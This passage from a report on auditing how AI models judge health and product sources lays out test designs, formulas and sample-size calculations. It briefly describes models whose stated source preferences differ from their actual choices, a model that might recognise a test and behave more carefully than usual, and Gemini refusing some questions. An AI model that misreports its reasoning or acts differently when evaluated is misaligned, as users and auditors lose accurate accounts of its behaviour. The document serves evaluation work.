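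An assistant answering in English may overlook sources in other languages. The German consumer organisation Stiftung Warentest, for example, has tested products since the 1960s, but the assistant may never search for its results. Lists made by English speakers tend to cover what English speakers read, and mostly English training text contains more praise for American experts than for Korean or Brazilian ones. Translating the question before searching would help, particularly for products made and tested outside English-speaking countries.

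The law helps some of the people and companies that an assistant describes falsely. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the American radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued, and in May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had warned about errors and the journalist hadn't believed the claim. The solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google after an AI Overview allegedly said that Minnesota's attorney general was suing Wolf River. The company says customers cancelled contracts as a result, a kind of loss Walters couldn't show.

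In the United States, public figures suing for defamation must also prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk. This is hard to show when no person wrote the statement. A complaint could help, because a company that lets its assistant repeat a falsehood after a warning can't claim ignorance as easily. In the European Union, individuals, but not companies, have a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, even if it doesn't damage their reputation.

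Defamation law is a poor tool for policing source rankings. A false claim that a brand paid a creator may be defamatory, but "her advice is unreliable" may count as opinion, and a creator whom the assistant silently ignores has no grounds to sue. The law can also make developers too cautious. An assistant designed to avoid every lawsuit would never mention that a named influencer had a discount code, even when the code was on the screen, and users would lose a true and useful warning.

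### Safeguards and what they cost

A developer could start by publishing its criteria for judging sources, with worked examples on which reasonable people would disagree. Sellers will read the criteria too. If author biographies and reference lists raise a site's rating, every affiliate site will soon have both. Khan and colleagues already advise organisations to monitor and manage how training data represents their brands, which honest and dishonest firms can do equally well. The developer should therefore favour criteria that are hard to fake, such as a test certificate the laboratory will confirm. It can publish the principle that coordinated posts count once while keeping its methods for detecting fake accounts secret. Some efforts to rank higher would be welcome, since a brand that publishes real test results for that reason still helps its customers.

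An assistant can give a reason for each important judgement in a few words, as in "I left out the brand's own figures because it hasn't published the study." It is harder to ensure that the stated reason is the real one. Khan and colleagues found that models often favoured different sources in practice from those they named as better when asked directly, so a user who asks an assistant which sources it trusts may get an inaccurate answer. A reason the user can check, such as a missing study, is more useful than a statement about trust.

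User control would let someone ask for European regulators, no affiliate sites, or more reports from people with dark skin. It would also reduce the power of any single ranking, because a billion people would no longer share one. But someone could also choose to hear only from influencers who sell peptides. The assistant should respect that choice for opinions and still give serious safety warnings. It should also be open about preferences it has inferred. According to Mowshowitz, the Model Spec has several new pages on using a person's history, which models should do silently or naturally where possible. That is fine for remembering an allergy, but if an assistant concludes from old chats that a user distrusts doctors and quietly cites fewer of them, the user can't correct that conclusion.

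Creators and companies need a way to request corrections that doesn't require an account or a lawyer. If an assistant's developer received 20,000 complaints a year and spent half an hour on each, the work would take 10,000 hours, or about six full-time staff, which a large AI company can afford. Abuse would probably be the bigger problem, because supplement brands have more time and lawyers than their critics. The developer should decide on evidence alone, give both sides' reasons and publish how often it rejects complaints. A developer can quickly fix a bad entry in a search index, but can't reliably edit one fact in a trained model. When the privacy group noyb complained in 2024 about a wrong date of birth in ChatGPT, it reported that OpenAI had offered to block the information but said it couldn't correct it.

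Outside audits can check whether a developer follows its own rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements about how the models should behave, using automatically generated prompts and other models as judges, and found gaps of up to 20%. A developer that publishes no rules about sources can't fail this kind of audit, because there is nothing to test against. Auditors must also repeat their work whenever the model changes, and if the developer pays them, they have a material connection of their own. Developers could instead pay into a common fund that assigns auditors, who could publish their findings without the developer's approval as long as they let it reply.

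## Testing how an assistant treats sources

A company can publish good rules about sources and still release an assistant that doesn't follow them. Two or three people can check for this with a set of questions and two tests. In the controlled test, they edit the pages a model reads, which shows what makes its answers change. In the live test, they ask the finished app the same questions and save everything it cites, which shows how often problems reach users.

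### Questions with agreed answers

The questions should cover skincare, supplements and fitness, with five kinds of question in each field. Each of the 15 combinations should have 12 questions, for a total of 180.

| Kind of question | Example | How to mark the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does it work? | Does creatine build strength? | Against the pooled trials |
| Is it safe? | Can I use retinol while pregnant? | Against official warnings and case reports |
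| What is in it, and is it legal? | Does this protein powder match its label? | Against laboratory tests and the law where the user lives |
| What is it like to use? | Does this sunscreen leave a film on dark skin? | By whether it reports what a range of users say |
| Is it good value? | Which of these magnesium capsules costs least per dose? | By calculation |

Tests work best with real users' questions, because people's own wording is often vague or leading. Allaham and Diakopoulos took many of their questions from Search Arena, a public collection of about 24,000 conversations with AI search tools. The collection includes a group of questions about supplements, vaccines and medicines.

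*Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine*, by Liu, Okuhara and colleagues, gives an example of how to set the correct answers for a test. The researchers asked Microsoft's Copilot, in Japanese, whether each of Japan's 30 best-selling supplements works against six conditions, such as joint pain. Two physicians used the evidence to grade each of the 180 pairs as effective, uncertain or ineffective, then graded Copilot's answers on the same scale. Copilot had three response modes at the time, which produced 540 answers. Only 33% matched the physicians' grades, which is what random guessing among three grades would score on average.

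Copilot called the supplement effective in 41% of its answers, while the physicians did so for only three of the 180 pairs. An assistant that never called anything effective would have made no false claims of effectiveness in this test. A team designing such a test should therefore include many treatments that work, such as benzoyl peroxide for acne. Copilot gave these answers in 2023, so the study's design is now more useful than its figures.

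When experts disagree, a team can use the Delphi process, in which the experts revise their answers over several rounds until they agree. *Benchmarking Generative AI Chatbots in Preventive Medicine* did this, and also hid each chatbot's name from the graders. If the experts still can't agree, the right answer to the test question is that the matter is unsettled.

The marking scheme should name likely mistakes, such as claiming that collagen reduces wrinkles. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AI Overviews on 3,611 health questions, using marking schemes written by physicians. Where the scheme included a general check for factual errors, 93% of overviews passed it, but where physicians had named a particular inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22% of overviews contained that claim.

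The form of the question matters too. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes an audit that *BMJ Open* published in 2026. The researchers asked five chatbots 50 questions each in February 2025. Half of the 250 answers were problematic, meaning they could plausibly lead someone to an ineffective treatment or to harm. Open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the roughly 50 worst answers. The chatbots did worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition.

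The researchers wrote these questions to push chatbots towards misinformation, so ordinary users may well get bad answers less often. A team can include leading questions but should report those results separately. It should also ask "Which supplements build muscle?" as well as "Does creatine build muscle?", since many people don't start with a product in mind.

### Editing the pages

For the controlled test, the team saves six pages for each question and gives them to the model in place of search results. The team then changes one thing at a time.

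| Edit | Before | After | What a good assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | A dermatologist makes the claim | A fitness influencer makes it | Changes its answer only if the speaker's knowledge matters to the question |
| Disclosure | None | "The maker paid for this video" | Discounts claims that help the maker, and tells the user |
| Followers | 2,000 | 2 million | Ignores the change when asked whether a product works |
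| Copies | One page makes the claim | Three pages make it in the same words | Hardly changes its answer |
| Statistic | 60% of 400 users improved, with a 95% interval of 55% to 65% | The same, with an interval of 59.9% to 60.1% | Stops relying on the figure |

The invented pages should stay offline and use made-up people and brands. A fake disclosure on a real creator's page would be a false accusation if it became public.

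The team should also show the pages in two orders. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the order of two reports, Qwen3.5-27B's choices shifted by 43.7 percentage points, while GPT-6 Sol's hardly changed. Adding irrelevant text to the prompt cut the effect of order on Qwen3.5-27B from 41.8 points to 16.0. A dummy edit of similar length, such as a new sentence about the speaker's kitchen, shows how much answers change when no important information has changed.

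Models may also move towards a claim just because they have read it. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions along with the answer of a "predictor" that was right 25% of the time, which is no better than chance with four options. Both models moved substantially towards the predictor's answer, even when its stated accuracy was 0%. To measure trust in a source, the team should therefore compare answers between two versions of the page that both contain the claim, rather than answers with and without the page.

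Each question has seven versions, one with the original pages, five with edits and one with a dummy edit. Showing each version in two orders and running everything three times produces 7,560 answers per model. Software can collect and grade most of them, but people need to check a sample.

### Saving what assistants cite

The controlled test can't show which pages an app finds, or whether its software removes disclosures before the model reads them. To find out, the team has to use the app itself and save every answer and cited page the same day, before the pages change.

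In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) tested Google's answers to 1,508 questions about baby care and pregnancy, drawn from a public set of real Bing searches. They sent the questions from New York over two days in April 2025, without logging in, and checked that the results were similar in other places. Because they saved the full code of each results page, they also found 157 overviews that Google had generated but hidden. The hidden overviews were more often irrelevant than the visible ones, and some contained anti-vaccination content.

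For 322 questions, Google showed both an overview and a featured snippet, a passage that it copies from one website. The two were inconsistent in about a third of cases, for example by giving different numbers. A small team can compare answers this way when it has no agreed answer to check them against, since two conflicting doses can't both be right for the same person.

Only 11% of the overviews suggested seeing a health professional. Hu and colleagues call this a concern but say nobody has established which questions need such advice. Someone who asks how long pregnancy lasts may not need it, so the 11% doesn't show how many overviews left out advice they should have included.

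If the team asks each of its 180 questions on two days, it will have 360 answers per assistant. In the study by Agnoli and colleagues, AI Overviews that cited anything averaged 8.5 sources. At that rate, those 360 answers would contain about 3,060 citations. Coding them at two minutes each would take about 100 hours, though many will lead to the same pages.

### Scoring the cited pages

The team should record each page's source type separately from whether the page earns money from the recommendation. Liu and colleagues combined the two. They report that 72.7% of Copilot's 3,081 citations led to unverified sources, mostly blogs and other unregulated health sites. But their "verified" group includes food and drug manufacturers' websites, which made up 7.8% of all citations. Counting those as unverified raises the share to 80.5%.

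*Turning Trust to Transactions* (2026), a study of affiliate marketing on YouTube, has a useful scheme for coding disclosures by whether they plainly state that the creator earns money and whether viewers can tell which links pay. The study's models applied these labels with F1 scores of about 97% to 99%. F1 falls both when a model misses disclosures and when it finds ones that aren't there. The models labeled video descriptions and shopping tabs, so the team would have to check them again on articles.

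Existing benchmarks can also help. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored 3,996 web pages that 12 AI models and search tools returned for 100 questions, 20 of them about shopping. It rated each page from one to five on eight measures, including accuracy, objectivity, the author's credentials and whether the owner and funding are clear. GPT-5 had the highest weighted score, 89 out of 100, and the other 11 systems scored between 78 and 83.

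Those 11 scores are too close to give a reliable ranking. An AI model did the grading, and its scores differed from those of two graduate students by 0.37 to 0.91 points on average, depending on the measure. Jin and colleagues made this comparison on only 45 pages, which they had also used to tune the grader, so its errors on new pages could well be larger. One of the researchers works for Gensee, whose search tool came third.

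SourceBench would be a poor guide to some of these questions. A forum thread would lose points because its users are anonymous, even though they know best whether a powder clumps. A sponsored dermatologist's page on a well-known website could score highly if it discloses the funding. The team should therefore score each page for the question it helps to answer.

In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), experts sorted the sources that AI models cite for political news into six types, including "commercial content". After a trial, rewriting the guidelines raised the experts' agreement from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A small team can do the same by having two people sort 50 pages, discuss every disagreement and rewrite the guidelines before they sort the rest.

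### The measures

The table gives a formula for each measure. P is the share of answers in which the assistant accepts a claim.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct answers ÷ answers to questions with an agreed answer |
| Source-swap effect | P(claim from source A) − P(same claim from source B) |
| Disclosure retention rate | Answers that tell the user about the payment ÷ answers that rest on a page disclosing one |
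| Repetition effect | P(claim with copies) − P(claim once) |
| Citation support | Cited sentences that their pages support ÷ cited sentences checked |
| Selectivity | Discount on bad evidence − discount on good evidence |

The source-swap effect and the repetition effect are related to, but simpler than, the source preference that Schuster and colleagues measured. If an assistant accepts a claim about wrinkles in 70% of answers when a dermatologist makes it and 55% when an influencer does, the source-swap effect is 15 percentage points. The effect should be close to zero when both speakers cite the same sound trial, and larger when the answer depends on the speakers' training.

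Percentage points can be misleading when a model starts out nearly certain. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses the weight of evidence instead:

w = ln( p₁ / (1 − p₁) ) − ln( p₀ / (1 − p₀) )

Here p₀ is the probability the model gives a claim before it reads a piece of evidence, and p₁ is the probability afterwards. Moving from 50% to 70% or from 90% to 95.5% gives a weight of about 0.85. This means the model has in effect assigned the evidence a likelihood ratio of e^0.85, or about 2.3. That would be far too high for a paid recommendation, which had a ratio of 1.1 in the earlier example.

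To measure disclosure retention, the team has to decide when an answer "rests on" a page. In the controlled test, the team can remove the page and see whether the recommendation disappears, but in the live test, coders have to judge whether the recommendation came from that page.

An assistant that added "this may be sponsored" to everything would score 100% on disclosure retention, so the team should also count how often the assistant mentions a payment when it has no evidence of one. The team should also publish the number of answers behind each rate. *Just Ask for a Table* measured hidden sponsorship only in replies that mentioned the sponsored flight, so the rate for a model that seldom mentioned it was based on few replies.

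Citation support has a similar weakness, because an assistant can improve its score by citing less. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, Claude gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, so a rate of fabricated references can't measure how reliable those answers were. The team should also report how many factual sentences have no citation. In the AI Overviews that Agnoli and colleagues examined, 20.8% of all statements were uncited factual claims.

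### Correcting an AI grader

An AI grader can check thousands of citations, but the team has to correct for its mistakes. Agnoli and colleagues used a model called HallOumi, which found that the cited pages supported 47.1% of 12,175 statements. Human coders then checked 100 statements and judged 67 of them supported. HallOumi agreed on 51 of those 67, which gives it a sensitivity of 0.761. It also agreed on 30 of the 33 unsupported ones, which gives it a specificity of 0.909. The standard correction is:

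true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With these figures, (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) gives 56.7%, the estimate Agnoli and colleagues report. The 95% interval runs from 45% to 69%, mainly because people checked only 100 statements. Checking 400 would make the interval about half as wide.

Liu and colleagues found at least one unsupported citation in 10% of Copilot's responses. This figure and Agnoli and colleagues' can't show which product cites more accurately, though Copilot's looks much better, because the studies counted different things. Liu and colleagues counted responses in which Copilot attributed a claim to a page that didn't contain it, while Agnoli and colleagues tested every cited statement they could.

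Accuracy and citation support need separate scores, because an answer can be poor even when its sentences are well supported. Agnoli and colleagues found practically no relationship between an overview's citation support and its score for accuracy and completeness, and overviews without citations scored about as well as the rest. One possible explanation is that the model writes the answer first and then looks for matching pages.

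### Why selectivity matters

An assistant can pass tests of scepticism by distrusting every source. Its discount on a claim is 1 − P, where P is the fraction of the time it accepts the claim. The table compares three hypothetical assistants on pairs of pages that make the same claim, one with good evidence and one with bad.

| Assistant | Accepts good evidence | Accepts bad evidence | Discount on bad | Discount on good | Selectivity |
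|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts nearly everyone | 90% | 85% | 15 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| Distrusts nearly everyone | 20% | 15% | 85 points | 80 points | 5 points |
| Checks the evidence | 85% | 25% | 75 points | 15 points | 60 points |

An assistant that distrusts nearly everyone scores no better on selectivity than one that trusts nearly everyone, because it would talk users out of benzoyl peroxide as readily as out of a useless serum. But a developer who looked only at the discount on bad evidence would choose it. It would also do well on the tests of followers and copies, because it accepts so little.

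The same calculation can be applied to the experiment in which Pradhan and Goley gave models a checklist of statistical errors, with their Source Preference Index in place of P. The checklist raised selectivity from 0.10 to 0.28 for GPT-5.4, from 0.01 to 0.22 for Opus 4.5, and from 0 to 0.12 for Qwen 32B. Qwen 32B's selectivity rose even though the checklist made it trust impossible statistics more, so a team should publish the two discounts along with the selectivity score.

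### How many answers are enough

Suppose 200 of an assistant's answers rest on pages that disclose a payment, and 120 of them tell the user. The disclosure retention rate is 60%, with a margin of

1.96 × √( 0.6 × 0.4 / 200 ) = 0.068

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 53% to 67%. If another model scores 50% on its own 200 answers, the team can't be confident that the first is better. With samples that small, it would miss a real ten-point difference about half the time. The number of answers it needs from each model is

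n = 7.85 × ( p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂) ) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For rates of 60% and 50%, n is about 385.

A team needs far fewer questions if it gives both models the same questions and pages, because it can then compare their answers question by question. Suppose that on 15% of questions only the first model mentions the payment, and on 5% only the second does. About 155 questions are then enough for a McNemar test, which uses only the questions on which the models differ. A question counts only if both answers rely on the paid page, so a set of 180 can lose only about 25.

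Collecting these answers in a live test would take much longer. If only 5% of live answers rest mostly on such pages, as in GetCited's count for ChatGPT, the team would need to collect 4,000 answers to find 200 that do.

Repeating a question also adds less information than asking a new one. If the 200 answers came from asking 40 questions five times each, and repeated answers had a correlation of 0.6, they would be worth only

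200 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 59

independent answers. The interval would widen to about 47% to 73%. Some repetition is still necessary, because a single run can be unusual. In *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, researchers asked each question three times, and Gemini sometimes refused to answer one, two or all three.

### What could make the results wrong

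The credibility labels depend on who sets them. The rules for labeling can be unfair even when coders apply them consistently and agree closely. NewsBench's guidelines, for example, classify Al Jazeera, but not the BBC, as state-controlled media, although Al Jazeera says it is editorially independent. For skincare, a panel of only dermatologists may undervalue what people with dark skin know from using a sunscreen. The team should include such users when it sets the labels, and publish the labels so that others can recalculate the scores.

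Labels that reward outward signs of quality can also mislead. *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (2026) found that commercial and professional practice websites use features such as medical review statements and recent dates, which may make up for their lack of institutional standing. In the study by Agnoli and colleagues, overviews gave slightly worse answers when their sources had more standard marks of transparency, such as named authors and dates.

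An AI grader may share the tested model's preferences. If both favour a famous clinic's website, the grader may too readily accept that the clinic's page supports a sentence. The team can reduce this bias by hiding the names of the website and the tested model, and by using graders from two companies. It should also have people check a sample of each tested model's answers, because a grader may be accurate on one model's answers and too lenient on another's. The choice of grader can change a result considerably, as it did in *Just Ask for a Table*.

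A model might also recognise the controlled test, perhaps because the brand is unfamiliar, and check more carefully than usual. To test for this, the team can feed the pages it saved in the live test back to the model. If the model mentions payments in 90% of these replays but in only 60% of live answers, the test doesn't reflect normal use. The model may have recognised the test, or the app's software may have removed the disclosures from the live pages. The developer can find out by reading the text that reached the model, but an outside team usually can't see it. The team can also make the test more realistic, for example by using archived copies of a page from before and after its publisher added a disclosure.

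Developers will train on any test that affects their reputation, and a model can learn the answers without learning to judge sources. The team can publish its method and half the questions, keep the rest private, and replace some questions regularly. NewsBench refreshes about 500 of its roughly 3,000 questions every month. A large gap between a model's scores on the public and private questions would suggest that it had learned the public answers.

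Results also go out of date. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested newer chatbots, such as ChatGPT 5.5, on questions about a wrist injury. It found inaccurate or misleading statements in 8 of 44 answers and no potentially harmful advice. Although these results look much better than those in *BMJ Open*, they can't show how much chatbots have improved because the questions were different and less adversarial.

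To measure improvement, a team has to rerun the same questions and keep good records. In its guidance on reporting studies of chatbot health advice, the international CHART Collaborative (2025) asks researchers to give the name and version of each model (*Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*). For an app, the team should also record the date, the country, the settings and whether the user was logged in, because a company can change how its app searches without renaming the model.
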